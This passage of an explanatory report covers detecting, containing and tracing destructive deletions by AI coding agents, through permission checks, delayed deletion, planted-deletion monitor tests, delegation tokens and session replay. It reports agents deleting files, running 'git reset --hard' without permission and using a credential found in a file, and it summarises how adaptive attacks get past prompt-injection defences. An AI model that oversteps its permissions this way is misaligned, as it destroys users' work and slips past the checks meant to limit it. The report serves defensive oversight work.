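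False positives also do less harm when no person has to read them. Anthropic points out that a wrongly blocked call usually causes only one retry, in which the agent looks for another way to do the job. A false positive rate that would give an engineer too many alarms to review can therefore be acceptable for a check that only denies calls.

But a check can prevent only the deletions it examines and recognises. A destructive `rm` looks like any other `rm`, so it lacks the recognisable patterns that Uber's secrets have. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a command that can run within the sandbox's limits proceeds without review, as did 93% of the actions in the snapshot of 10,000. The sandbox usually lets the agent change files in its project folder, so the agent could presumably delete uncommitted work there without review.

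Asking a person is not a dependable substitute. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, compared with 61% of the plans it presents for approval. That difference is weak evidence of carelessness, because most individual commands are safe. Better evidence comes from Anthropic's experiment with planted dangerous commands, in which testers blocked about 17% of them early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. The testers may have taken less care in a test environment than they would with their own files, but it's still hard to trust approvals given after so many prompts.

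People also turn off permission prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks, and Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's own users had allowed every command beginning with `python`. That rule lets an agent run almost any script, including one that deletes files.

Anthropic argues that auto mode is safer than manual approval in real use too. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of the manually approved ones contained an unrequested action with harm on the scale of deleting rows from a production database, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. A language model judged which sessions contained such actions, and people may use the two modes for different kinds of work, so auto mode may not be the cause of the difference. Harmful actions also still occur in auto mode and need to be detected. Anthropic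 still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

Calls that could immediately destroy a critical asset should therefore go through a check that can block them before they run, with log monitoring to detect whatever gets through. The logs also show operators when the check is failing. If a database disappears after an approved call, the request record shows what the check allowed. If a database disappears and there is no request record, the call probably took a route that the check didn't cover.

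### Delayed deletion and versioned storage

A late alarm is much more useful if the storage system keeps the old data for a while. Soft deletes, also called delayed deletion, do this for deleted objects. Versioned storage keeps the earlier contents of both overwritten and deleted objects.

The operator can then recover the data if

`time to detect + time to respond < time the old data survives`

A daily check would have been useless for the 48,218 files, which had no such protection. With a 48-hour delay, the same check would leave at least 24 hours to restore them. The alarm matters as much as the delay, because the system still removes the data on the third day if nobody notices the deletion.

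The extra time also makes false alarms easier to handle. An engineer who has two days can review doubtful deletions in the morning, when they can consult the inventory and the person who requested the work. An alert needs to wake someone only if a deletion doesn't allow this extra time or is already causing an outage.

The right delay depends on how quickly the operator notices losses. Two days is long enough if a daily check is working. If the operator relies on people to notice, the range of 13 hours to 60 days suggests that rarely opened data needs a delay of months. Longer delays cost more in storage and may conflict with a duty to erase personal data.

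Unlike delayed deletion, versioned storage protects against overwriting. If an agent replaces a price list with invented prices, delayed deletion doesn't help because no object was deleted, but versioned storage keeps the earlier list. Neither method helps much if the agent's credentials let it remove old versions or shorten the delay. An attempt to do either should raise an alarm, like any other removal of a safeguard.

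An agent's built-in undo feature may cover less than users expect. Claude Code's undo feature tracks changes made with Claude's file-editing tools but not files deleted, moved or copied through shell commands, according to documentation cited in Türkiye Gazetesi's *Yapay zeka ajanı 48 bin dosyayı sildi*. Most of the large local deletions in the public record were made through shell commands.

### Testing a monitor with planted deletions

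An operator can't measure the detection rate from ordinary logs, because real destructive calls are rare and the ones nobody noticed can't be counted. Engineers can instead run deletions they know to be destructive on a copy of the system and count how many raise an alarm.

The copy must have its own credentials and no links to live data. This precaution is easy to get wrong, since the 48,218 files disappeared during work on a test copy. *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* (Tom's Hardware) reports another case in which the test itself caused the loss.

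The planted deletions should vary as much as real ones do. A useful set would include a folder deleted with `rm`, another deleted by a Python script, a database update without a `WHERE` clause, an emptied file, a backup whose retention period is cut to one day, and a deletion spread over several hours. Thirty copies of one command would mostly test a single rule. Someone other than the person who wrote the rules should choose the cases, because that person will tend to pick deletions the rules already cover.

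Each test also needs a harmless version for comparison. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) compares how often monitors fire in paired runs, one clean and one containing an error. A monitor that raises the same alarm when an agent deletes a scratch table as when it deletes the customer table has not distinguished the harmless deletion from the destructive one.

Suppose the monitor detects 28 of 30 planted deletions, or 93%. With so few tests, the true rate could be quite different. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for the uncertainty of a proportion, is

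`(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 - p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)`

where *p* is the measured proportion, *n* is the number of tests, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With *p* = 28/30 and *n* = 30, the interval runs from about 79% to 98%. The monitor might therefore miss one destructive deletion in five, or only one in fifty. Even a perfect 30 out of 30 would leave the lower end at 89%. If the monitor detected 280 of 300, the interval would narrow to between 90% and 96%.

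The formula treats the tests as independent samples of the deletions the operator will face. No calculation can correct for a kind of deletion that nobody included in the tests, so the operator should add a test case after each real miss, as OpenAI did when it turned its incidents into tests.

The false positive rate is easier to measure, because ordinary traffic includes many harmless calls. At a rate of 0.5%, nearly every alarm is false, so the operator can estimate the rate by counting every alarm. At one in 55,000, about half of the alarms would be real, so somebody has to investigate each one and count only the false ones. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 55,000, the operator would need about 165,000 harmless calls without a false alarm, which takes less than two days at 100,000 calls a day.

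The same tests can measure response time. The operator should record when each planted deletion began, when the alarm arrived and when the deletion stopped or the recovery started. Some tests should happen at night and without warning, because an engineer who is waiting for the alarm will respond faster than one who is asleep.

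## Tracing a deletion to an agent and a person

After stopping a deletion or starting a recovery, an operator will usually want to know who deleted the data. "Who" can mean the process (the running program) that deleted it, the person the process was working for, or the person responsible for the loss. Good logs can identify the process, but they can identify the person it was working for only if the agent has an identity separate from its user's and the logs record both. Logs can also help establish who was responsible, but they can't settle it, because responsibility also depends on what people knew and what their jobs required.

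### A false accusation in March 2026

Investigators can misidentify even the process that caused a deletion. In *Claude Code runs Git reset –hard origin/main against project repo* (2026), mthwsjc_ directed Hacker News readers to issue 40710 in Claude Code's GitHub repository. The person who filed the issue reported that every ten minutes, Claude Code ran `git fetch origin`, which downloads the newest commits from a server, and then `git reset --hard origin/main`, which resets the local files to match those commits and discards any uncommitted edits.

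The evidence looked thorough. Bob (2026), in *The Invisible Git Bomb in Your AI Coding Agent*, lists the main points:

- Git's reflog, its own record of where a branch has pointed, had more than 95 entries at exact ten-minute intervals.
- When the author edited a file and waited, the edit vanished on schedule.
- A file-watching program recorded git's lock files appearing at the moment of each reset.
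- Claude Code was the only program the author found using the repository.

The author had also checked the list of running processes every 0.1 seconds and found no git process around the time of the resets, so Claude Code seemed to be resetting the files internally, without starting git. Bob repeated the accusation as fact.

A Hacker News commenter called Jarred investigated and replied that Claude Code had no code that started this command. He guessed that the developer had set up a repeating prompt or a scheduled job, but that was also wrong. Within about half a day of the post, the issue's author found the real cause, a tool they had built and were testing on the same computer. The tool's settings pointed at the working directory, so it reset that directory each time it checked the server for changes.

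The author was right about what had happened to the files, but neither the reflog nor the file watcher identified the process that changed them. A reflog entry includes a name and email address, but git takes these from its settings, so they would normally be the developer's no matter which program ran the command.

Checking the process list every 0.1 seconds produces a series of snapshots, and a short process can start and finish between two of them. If a process lasts *d* seconds, and *d* is less than 0.1, the chance that a snapshot catches it is

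`d / 0.1`

If a reset takes 0.02 seconds, it has a 20% chance of appearing in a snapshot. An hour of monitoring covers six resets, so the chance of missing all six is 0.8⁶, or about 26%. The missing fetch is harder to explain, because contacting a remote server usually takes longer than 0.1 seconds. The author may have watched only a few resets or searched the process list too narrowly.

Event-based recording doesn't have these gaps, because the kernel reports every program as it starts, however briefly it runs. Commenters recommended `execsnoop`, a script that does this on Linux. It could have produced entries like these invented ones:

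```
10:20:00.412  process 51877  parent 4410  git fetch origin
10:20:01.035  process 51902  parent 4410  git reset --hard origin/main
```

The parent is the process that started the command. The test tool was still running between resets, so looking up process 4410 in the ordinary process list would have shown that it was the test tool.

Zhang writes in *Claude Code's Silent Git Reset* that the tool used GitPython, a Python library for controlling git, and suggests that such a tool starts no separate git process. This is doubtful, because GitPython normally runs the git program for commands like `reset`. Some other libraries do change a repository from inside their own process, so a log of program starts would have no git entry. To capture those changes, the kernel-level record also has to include file writes and the process that made each one.

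The resets would have continued if the author had closed Claude Code for ten minutes, a much simpler test that another Hacker News commenter suggested.

The accusation was easy to believe because Claude Code does sometimes run `git reset --hard`. Zhang cites an earlier issue in which it did so without permission and destroyed hours of work. An operator who has seen an agent delete things before should be especially careful not to treat that as evidence about a new deletion.

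### Joining three logs

A kernel-level record can connect a local change to a process, but a remote deletion leaves entries on several systems. Suppose a museum's agents remove old files with a tool called `prune_storage`. In a session that Ana started, an agent calls the tool, which deletes a bucket of scans from past exhibitions. The invented logs contain these entries:

```
harness  10:41:07  call-0061  sess-0518, user ana     prune_storage {"older_than": "1y"}
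gateway  10:41:07  call-0061  server storage-tools    credential media-agent
cloud    10:41:12  call-0061  credential media-agent  DeleteBucket exhibition-scans
```

The cloud entry shows which bucket was deleted, but not Ana's involvement. The harness entry records Ana's name and session but not the bucket, because the tool itself worked out which files were old. An investigator can connect the two by searching all three logs for the correlation identifier, `call-0061`. The gateway entry confirms the route and shows which credential the gateway attached.

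Every program between the harness and the cloud service has to pass the identifier on. The harness should generate it, so that the model can't reuse one from another call, and the tool server has to send it to the cloud service in a field that the audit log keeps. If the service has no such field, the operator can give each session its own temporary credential. The audit log will usually show which credential was used, and therefore which session used it.

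Now suppose nobody set up the identifier, and a colleague, Ben, had a session running at the same time:

```
harness  10:41:07  sess-0518, user ana     prune_storage {"older_than": "1y"}
harness  10:41:10  sess-0519, user ben     prune_storage {"older_than": "1y"}
cloud    10:41:12  credential media-agent  DeleteBucket exhibition-scans
```

Ana's call caused the deletion, after the tool spent five seconds searching for old files. Ben's call found nothing to delete, but it is closest in time to the deletion, so matching by time would blame his session. Looking at every call in the ten seconds before the deletion would include both calls, but wouldn't show which one caused it.

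The problem gets worse as a company runs more agents. If 20 agents each make one such call per minute, a ten-second window contains an average of 3.3 unrelated calls. If the calls are independent, the chance that the window contains none is about 4%.

Sometimes no single session caused the damage. The newsletter spikelab describes a repository in which ten Claude Code sessions shared one git index, the file that lists what goes into the next commit. The index became corrupted between 03:29 and 03:33. In spikelab's explanation, one session briefly removed or renamed the index, and another found it missing and created a new one containing a single file. Each command would have been harmless alone, so even perfect identifiers would trace the damage to two sessions.

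### Where the chain breaks

Coding agents often run on a developer's computer, where command-line programs are already logged in as that developer. If Ana's agent deletes a bucket with her login, the cloud log shows Ana, just as it would if she had typed the command herself. Kernel-level records from her computer may still distinguish the two, because only the agent's commands descend from the harness process.

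When several programs share a key, the audit log identifies only the key. The operator can compare network addresses, but the programs may all run on one server.

A service account is an identity for a program, not a person. Giving each agent its own service account is better than using a shared key because the log then identifies the agent. The log still doesn't identify the user, and a company assistant might work for 200 people through a single service account.

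When an agent uses a credential it found in a file, the log can point to the wrong program. The token at PocketOS was meant for managing domains, so an investigator with only Railway's log might have started with PocketOS's domain scripts. Issuing each credential to one program and keeping a list of which program has which credential helps only while no other program uses that credential.

An agent can also start **sub-agents** to do parts of a job. A report on Cursor's forum, *Agent parallel subagents overwrite dirty worktree / destructive git recovery wastes tokens*, describes several sub-agents editing overlapping files at once and overwriting each other's work. Attempts to recover, reportedly with `git reset --hard` and similar commands, then wiped older uncommitted work. If all the sub-agents log under one session number, nobody can tell which of them ran the reset. Each sub-agent's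 log entries need to include its own identifier and that of the agent that started it.

If an agent creates a scheduled job at 3 p.m. that deletes files at 3 a.m., the session may have ended hours before the deletion, and the kernel-level record will show the scheduler as the parent process. The operator can link the deletion to the session by logging the creation of every job and writing the session number into the job itself.

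The harness can also run background commands that the model never requested. In *Cursor IDE silently runs git stash + git reset HEAD*, Dmitry_Razumovskiy reported losing all uncommitted changes in the middle of an agent session. Cursor's team replied that the user should be able to recover the changes from git's stash, where git sets edits aside. They said an internal workspace operation appeared to have run the commands, but they were still looking for the exact trigger. If this explanation is right, a log of tool calls would have no entry for the reset, and blaming the model would be a mistake even though the agent's own software ran the reset.

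**Several people may instruct one agent**, for example in a shared chat channel. Ana might ask it to free up space, and Ben might add that old scans can be deleted. A log with one `user` field will probably show whoever started the session. The harness should log the sender of every message, although working out which message led to the deletion is a separate problem.

### Impersonation and delegation

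Several of these breaks come from giving the agent its user's identity. OAuth, a family of standards that let a program use a service for someone without that person's password, includes a standard alternative. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, describes how a program can trade one token for another and distinguishes two possible results.

With impersonation, the new token identifies only the user. The service that receives it can't tell the agent from Ana, so its log can't either. With delegation, the token identifies both, and the agent acts openly as Ana's representative. A delegation token for the museum might contain this:

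```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.museum.example",
  "aud": "https://storage.museum.example",
  "sub": "ana@museum.example",
  "act": {
    "sub": "storage-agent"
  }
}
```

Each line is a claim, a statement by the server that issued the token. `iss` identifies that server, and `aud` identifies the service that should accept the token. The first `sub` (subject) identifies Ana, the person on whose behalf the request is made. `act` (actor) identifies the party using her authority.

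To get this token, the harness sends the login server one token that represents Ana and another that represents the agent. If it sends only Ana's, the result is impersonation, because delegation requires both. Even with both, the login server may omit the actor from the token it issues, so the operator has to check the issued tokens.

The actor claim can also describe a chain. If the storage agent hands the job to a sub-agent called `file-checker`, the claim becomes

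`"act": {"sub": "file-checker", "act": {"sub": "storage-agent"}}`

The outermost actor is the current one, and the earlier ones are nested inside it. Jones and colleagues call the earlier actors "informational only", so a service must ignore them when deciding whether to allow a request. An investigator can still use them if the service logs the whole claim.

The token identifies an agent but not a session, so if Ana has two sessions open with the same agent, the operator still needs a correlation identifier to tell them apart. Many such tokens also work for whoever holds them, so if another agent found this one in a file and used it, the log would wrongly list `storage-agent` as the actor. The token also shows only that the agent had some of Ana's authority, not that she asked for this deletion.

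### Microsoft's agent identities

By 2026, Microsoft had built separate agent identities into Entra, its system for managing logins. The security company Red Canary divides agents that use Entra Agent ID into three types, which leave different traces in the sign-in logs:

| How the agent works | Who appears as the user | How to recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomously, under its own identity | Nobody | An entry in the service account log with `agentType` set to `agenticAppInstance` |
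| Through a user account of its own | The agent's account | `agentSubjectType` is `agentIDuser` |
| On behalf of a signed-in person | The person | `agentType` is `agenticAppInstance`, but `agentSubjectType` is `notAgentic` |

These labels are easy to misread. In the last row, `notAgentic` describes the person, so a search that excludes every entry with that value would miss entries from agents working for people. In the middle row, the user field contains an agent's account that looks like an employee's.

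Graeber, in *Investigating suspicious AI workflows in Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, works through a staged example in which an agent sent a suspicious email on his behalf. He joined three logs:

1. The log from Exchange, Microsoft's email service, contained his address, the agent's identifier, the recipient and the subject line.
2. The log from Graph, the API through which the agent sent the email, had the same token identifier and request identifier. It also corrected a misleading detail. The Exchange entry gave a network address belonging to Microsoft, while the Graph entry had the address from which the request really came.
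3. The sign-in log had the token identifier again, along with the agent's name, Agent001, and the permissions in the token.

The token identifier has a different field name in each log, so an investigator has to know which fields correspond. Matching the entries by time would have been less reliable. The email went out at 15:27:05. The sign-in entry lists the sign-in at 15:26:45, but the entry itself is timestamped 15:28:55, so someone who sorted by that timestamp would place the sign-in after the email. The other two logs record that the token was issued at 15:21:45.

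No field explicitly records that the agent was acting for Graeber. He inferred it from the two agent fields, after reproducing each kind of sign-in to see what it left in the logs. A separate audit entry shows that about 20 minutes before the email, he consented to let agents of this kind act for him. That is evidence of general permission, but no entry contains the request that led to the email.

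Entra's audit log records changes to the identity directory, such as adding a user or deleting an application. According to Microsoft, an entry can show whether an agent initiated a change, performed it or was its target, and which blueprint (the template for a group of agents) the agent came from. Programs that fetch the log through Graph must include a special header in their requests to receive two of the agent labels, including the one for an agent's user account. A monitor that omits the header could miss some agents. To trace a deleted database or storage bucket, the operator also needs the log of the service that held it.

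### Draft standards and OpenTelemetry

Entra's labels work within Microsoft's systems, but an agent's work often crosses several companies' services. Two proposals from 2026, both Internet-Drafts, would make the actor claim more consistent. Internet-Drafts are working documents that anyone can submit, and they expire after six months unless renewed.

McGuinness (2026) observes in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that existing standards provide the actor claim but no consistent way to use it across token types or to state what kind of entity the actor is. Without an agreed way to state this, a service can't tell from the name `storage-agent` whether the actor is an AI agent or an ordinary program.

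*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) is a draft proposal for recording the chain of actors when work passes through several agents. RFC 8693 allows nested actors but has no common rules for preserving and checking the chain each time a program exchanges a token, so one service could drop the earlier actors without the next service detecting it. The draft defines six formats, three that declare the chain and three that make it verifiable. Within each group, the formats differ in how much of the chain they reveal. Hiding part of the chain protects privacy but may leave an investigator with less evidence.

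Developers can use the agent and conversation identifiers in OpenTelemetry's conventions to find out which software ran. TinyFish, an AI company, points out that the identifiers don't cover who authorised the agent or what limits that person set. The conventions also have no attribute for whether a policy permitted a tool call or a person approved it, and no way to link an approval to the action it covered.

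An operator can record these facts in custom fields. Each request record should include at least the user's verified identity, the agent's identity, and a reference to any approval. The approval record should contain the exact tool call the person saw, because the agent could otherwise change the arguments afterwards. The harness or login server has to fill in these fields, because a name supplied by the model would be unverified.

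Some tool servers have no verified identity to log. TinyFish cites a security scan of roughly 2,000 MCP servers, none of which required authentication. Such a server can log a tool call and perhaps the network address it came from, but any name attached to the call is unverified.

### Responsibility

Suppose the museum has logged everything and traced the lost scans to Ana's session. She had asked the agent to free up space. A month earlier, Ben had given `media-agent` permission to delete whole buckets, and last week a developer, Carla, had changed `prune_storage` to count any bucket without recent visits as old.

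Logs can establish all three facts if they include the user's messages, permission changes and each tool's version. They can't show whether Ana knew that the bucket held the only copy, whether Ben had asked for a narrower permission and been refused, or whether anyone had told Carla that some archives are rarely opened. The museum would have to ask them, and their answers might matter more than whose name is on the session.

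The museum can make this easier by listing an owner for every agent identity and service account, as it does for databases. The owner must then answer questions about a deletion and fix the permissions, but being listed as the owner is not evidence of having caused the loss.

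## Tracing a deletion to an instruction

Once the logs have linked a deletion to a session, an investigator can look for the text that led to it. The user's last message is the obvious candidate, but the model reads far more than that before it chooses a tool call. Suppose Ana asks the museum's agent to free up some space, and 40 minutes later it deletes a folder called `scans-2019`. Before the deletion, the model had read these invented texts:

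| Source | Text |
|---|---|
| System instructions, from the operator | Keep the disk below 80% full |
| A file in the project folder | Scans over five years old can go once they are archived |
| Ana's first message | Free up some space |
| A tool result | Disk 93% full, largest folder `scans-2019` |
| Stored memory from an earlier session | No need to check with Ana about old scans |
| Ana's last message | Go ahead and finish up |

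Ana's last message let the agent continue but didn't name anything to delete. The other texts could have led to the deletion, alone or in combination, or the model could have made it even though none of them called for it.

The cause may lie far back in the session. *LongRCA Bench* (2026) labels the step where the trouble began in each of 1,140 agent runs. The median run had 145 steps, 48 of them after the labelled one, so reading only the last 48 steps would miss the start of the trouble in about half the runs.

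### Following the data

An investigator can take each value in the deletion request and search backwards for where it first appeared in the session. The path `scans-2019` came from the tool result about disk space. At PocketOS, the same search could have led from the deletion request to the file where the agent found the API token.

A plain text search won't always find where a deleted path came from, because the agent can join two parts of a path, decode a value or use a wildcard. The full path then appears nowhere in the session. If an identifier first appears in the deletion request, the model may have made it up, or the harness may have cut off the tool result that contained it.

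When an agent has stored memory, an investigator may have to search earlier sessions for the source of an instruction. Suppose the agent wrote the note about not checking with Ana in August, when it summarised an email from a contractor. Zhang and colleagues recommend logging whether an agent's intermediate outputs later become inputs. Without that log, the note would look like something Ana had told the agent.

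Data tracing shows how the deletion became possible, but not why the agent chose it. For example, the tool result might have listed 30 folders, of which the agent deleted one. An identifier also isn't suspicious just because it came from a tool. *Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send money to Alice. The agent has to look up her account number, but the user chose Alice. The paper also cites the developers of Agent-Sentry, a security system, who observed harmless actions in which every argument came from untrusted text.

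### Replaying the session without one item

To test whether an item mattered, the investigator can restore the session to a point before the deletion, remove the item and let the same model continue. A model can respond differently to the same text, so both versions need many runs. The effect of the item is

`effect = P(deletion with the item) - P(deletion without it)`

Suppose the museum tests the stored note, and the agent tries to delete `scans-2019` in 18 of 20 runs with the note and 3 of 20 without it. The estimated effect is 0.90 - 0.15 = 0.75. With so few runs, the 95% interval is wide, from about 0.46 to 0.87 (by Newcombe's method, which combines a Wilson interval for each proportion). The note clearly made the agent more likely to attempt the deletion, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

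The 0.75 is the difference between the two deletion rates, not the probability that the note caused this particular deletion. If the rates are exact, 90 of every 100 runs with the note end in a deletion, and at most 15 of those 90 would have ended in one without it. The note therefore caused the deletion in at least 75 of the 90, or 83%.

A single rerun without the note is weak evidence that the note caused the deletion. If the agent deletes the folder half the time either way, there is an even chance that the folder will survive that rerun and the note will wrongly appear responsible. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, measured how often failed runs recover by themselves. They restored 62 failed runs to a random step, repeated the agent's original action there and let the agent continue. It succeeded in 27.7% of these continuations, even though nothing had been corrected.

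The starting point of the replay also affects the result. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) keeps everything before the decision fixed and changes only what the model reads at that point, because a rerun of the whole task can diverge for unrelated reasons. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) similarly keeps the logged steps and removes one of ten search results. However, keeping the earlier steps can hide the effect of an instruction that shaped them. If Ana's agent had read the note early on and written a plan to delete the old scans, a replay that removed the note but kept the plan might still end in a deletion.

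Starting the rerun before the agent read the note avoids this, but the agent then makes every later choice again. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, points out that this can make an irrelevant early step seem to matter, because the agent also repeats the step that did matter and may choose differently there. Shah therefore has the agent choose again at each step in turn and finds the last step where this still clearly changes the outcome.

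Removing the note also shortens the session, which could affect the model. The investigator can check this by replacing the note with a harmless one of the same length. It helps if the replacement also appears to come from the same source. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) cites an experiment in which moving identical wrong claims between sources, such as the user, a tool and the model's own reasoning, raised the rate at which models corrected them by 23 to 93 percentage points.

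### Two sufficient instructions

Removing one item at a time fails when either of two items is enough to cause the deletion. Suppose that in another session, a project file and a stored note both tell the agent to delete old scans:

| Items in the session | Runs with a deletion |
|---|---|
| File and note | 18 of 20 |
| File only | 18 of 20 |
| Note only | 18 of 20 |
| Neither | 1 of 20 |

Removing only the file or only the note changes nothing, so an investigator who tested them separately would conclude that neither was responsible. Removing both has an effect of 0.90 - 0.05 = 0.85.

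The Shapley value, a formula from game theory, divides this effect between the items by averaging what each one adds over every order in which they could enter the session. The file raises the deletion rate by 0.85 if it comes first and adds nothing if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.425, the same as the note's.

The reverse problem arises when the agent deletes the folder only if both items are there. Removing either one prevents the deletion, so each appears to have the full effect and the two add up to twice the true total. Shah tested the Shapley method on an artificial process that failed only when two particular steps both went wrong. The method gave those steps 0.44 and 0.45 and a third, irrelevant step about zero, for a sum of 0.909 compared with a correct total of 0.91. The calculation worked in this test, where the correct total was known, but Shah did not validate it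 on real agents' failures.

The number of combinations also grows quickly. Ten items can be present or absent in 1,024 combinations, and running each combination 20 times would take 20,480 replays. Shah's program tests a random sample of the combinations. In most investigations, testing the most likely items one by one and then removing them all together would be enough.

### Model versions, system state and simulated tools

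A replay needs the same model version, but providers withdraw old ones. Running the session on a newer model is weak evidence of how the original model behaves. The harness should therefore log the exact version and settings, and the investigator should run the replay while that version is still available.

Shah notes that the same version of a model can give different answers when it runs on a provider's servers, even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove random choice. This happens because the way the provider groups requests causes small rounding differences. A model on Shah's own computer with a fixed random seed repeated its actions exactly.

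The files and databases must also be as they were before the deletion. If the agent lists the museum's disk again afterward, `scans-2019` won't be there. Even a snapshot may leave something out. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved a test system at 24 points and compared restored copies with the original run. When tools failed at random 5% of the time, the copies diverged from the original at 9 of the 24 points. When tools failed 20% of the time, they diverged at 20. The restored copies always agreed with one another. The snapshots had left out the position in the sequence of random numbers that decided when a tool failed, and saving that position removed every difference.

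Checking restored copies only against each other can give false reassurance. The experiment used a fixed program instead of a language model, and its final result was the same every time, so it doesn't show how much such differences would change a real agent's behaviour.

The replay also must not delete anything real. The harness can stop each run when the model requests the deletion, since the investigator only needs to count requests. For earlier steps, simulated tools can return the logged results as long as the agent makes the same calls. If the agent makes a new call, such as checking whether the scans are in the archive, the log has no result to return, and an invented one could affect whether the agent requests the deletion. The investigator then has to run the query on a restored copy of the archive or count the run as inconclusive.

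### Re-execution as a test for injected instructions

Some security programs use a similar test to catch prompt injection before a tool call runs. *MELON* (2025) runs the agent a second time with a neutral prompt in place of the user's task. If the agent still makes a similar tool call, the call probably came from an instruction in a tool result.

*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) does the reverse. It keeps the user's request and runs the agent a second time with the tool results rewritten so that they still supply facts but are less able to direct the agent. If a call disappears in the second run, an injected instruction probably caused it. The second run gets the original history at each step so that the two runs don't differ for other reasons.

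He et al. tested AttriGuard with four models on two collections of tasks. None of the fixed attacks succeeded, the agents completed about 3% fewer ordinary tasks, and token use roughly doubled. They then ran an automated attack that used knowledge of the defence to refine its text over many attempts. It succeeded 6.6% of the time against AttriGuard with Gemini 2.5, and between 29.5% and 82.0% of the time against the other defences in the comparison.

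These tests measure what influenced an action, which doesn't establish whether the action was authorised. *CausalArmor* (2026) removes parts of the input to compare how strongly the user's request and untrusted text each support an action. Ahad and colleagues rebuilt this measure and applied it to 24 invented cases. They kept the authorised action the same but moved one value it needed, such as an account number, from the user's message to a legitimate tool result. This made the action look more like an attack in all 24 cases. Unauthorised actions still scored worse overall, but on average, moving the value changed the score more than making the action unauthorised did.

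On these cases, AttriGuard blocked 47.1% of the authorised actions and 36.3% of the unauthorised ones, a difference that could be due to chance. In a separate test with working agents and conflicting outside text, it reduced the unauthorised outcome from 24.3% of runs to 2.9%. AttriGuard can therefore prevent harm, but a block is poor evidence that an injection took place. For instance, if a user asks an agent to delete the oldest backup, the agent has to look up which one that is, so even the correct deletion depends on a tool result.

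He and colleagues exclude cases where the user hands the whole decision to a document, for example by asking the agent to complete a to-do list that an attacker can edit. If somebody has added "delete the old scans" to the list, an agent that deletes them is doing what the user asked. An investigator would have to find out who added the line and whether they were entitled to.

### Asking a model to find the responsible step

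The third method is to give the log to a language model and ask which step caused the failure. The Who&When benchmark of 2025 tested this on failed runs by teams of agents, with each run labelled with the agent and step at fault. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, cite accuracies of 25.5% and 8.8% for finding the step on the benchmark's two parts, while Shah gives about 14% as the best result. *AgenTracer*, a paper that introduced a small model trained for the task, reports accuracies mostly below 10% for general reasoning models. The models tested are all now old.

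A larger successor, *Who&When Pro*, has 12,326 failed runs. To create each one, the developers replayed the first part of a successful run exactly and then injected an error. According to *ReCast* (2026), they kept only the runs that the error caused to fail, so the injected step is known to have contributed to the failure.

The scores are higher but hard to interpret. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, tested three models on 311 runs of an agent that plays text games. GPT-4.1 found the step with the injected error in 58.8% of the runs, Claude Sonnet 5 in 57.2% and o3 in 56.3%. A simple word-based classifier found it in all 311, even though it read each step separately and so couldn't compare a claim with what had happened earlier. The injected errors evidently had recognisable wording. On another benchmark, a similar classifier found 65.7% of injected errors but only 20.0%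 of the errors agents had made themselves. GPT-4.1 found 54.5% of these natural errors, though there were only 55 of them.

A step's position can also reveal whether it caused the failure. On the datasets that Naagarajan and Streif examined, a rule that always named the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time. In their own dataset of simulated customer service, most failures were omissions, in which the agent stopped too early. Only 66 of the 596 failures had a step that replay could confirm as making the goal unreachable, and on failures of that kind the last-step rule did little better than chance.

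Destructive deletions resemble those 66 failures more than the other 530, because one action does the damage. The closest match in these benchmarks is *ReplayRCA*, where agents in a simulated shop issue refunds, cancel orders and adjust stock, none of which they can undo. Canale and Soulis have a model read a failed run and propose one replacement action, and the original agent continues from there. They score the proposal without labels, as the agent's success rate after the replacement minus its success rate when it repeats its original action.

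The best of 13 models, Grok 4.7, scored 51.3 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 40 to 63. No difference between models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and five of the 62 failures could not be repaired by any model. When GPT-6 Luna diagnosed the same runs a second time, it chose the same step in 74% of them, so an investigator who asks a model again might get a different answer.

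The museum already knows which tool call deleted the scans. It wants to know which text, if any, led the agent to make that call, and none of these benchmarks measures that for deletions. Canale and Soulis also acknowledge that a replacement action can repair a run without addressing the original cause. A model's answer and the agent's own later explanation are still useful as sources of candidates for replay.

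### Ambiguity, model error or injection

The evidence from all three methods can support different explanations of the same deletion.

| Explanation | Supporting evidence | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous request | People who read the request without knowing the outcome disagree about whether it covers the deletion | The request clearly names what to keep |
| Model error | The agent chose the wrong target, invented an identifier or skipped a check that its instructions required | The agent correctly followed an instruction it had good reason to trust |
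| Injection | Outside text called for the deletion, the agent read it beforehand, and removing it makes the deletion less likely | The agent never read the text, or no combination of removals that includes it has an effect |

The readers should not know the outcome, because hindsight can make a request look reckless. Replaying the session with a clearer request is weaker evidence of ambiguity. If Ana had written "free up space but keep all scans", the agent would probably have kept the folder, but the extra warning might also have prevented a mistake that ambiguity didn't cause.

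Establishing injection requires evidence about who wrote the text as well as the effect it had. In the museum's case, the note came from a contractor's email, and the replay suggests that it made the deletion much more likely. But the contractor may have been writing in good faith about a different set of scans. Replay can't show whether somebody planted an instruction, though the email's sender, date and full wording could help to show this.

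A deletion can have more than one cause. Ana's request was vague, and the agent didn't check that the scans were in the archive, although the project file required it to. The note may also have made the agent less likely to ask her. If the museum recorded only "prompt injection" as the cause, it might start filtering emails without fixing the missing archive check.

Failing to reproduce a deletion doesn't rule out a model error. If the agent makes the mistake that causes the deletion in 5% of runs, 20 replays have a 36% chance of showing no deletion.

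### Reporting an undecided cause

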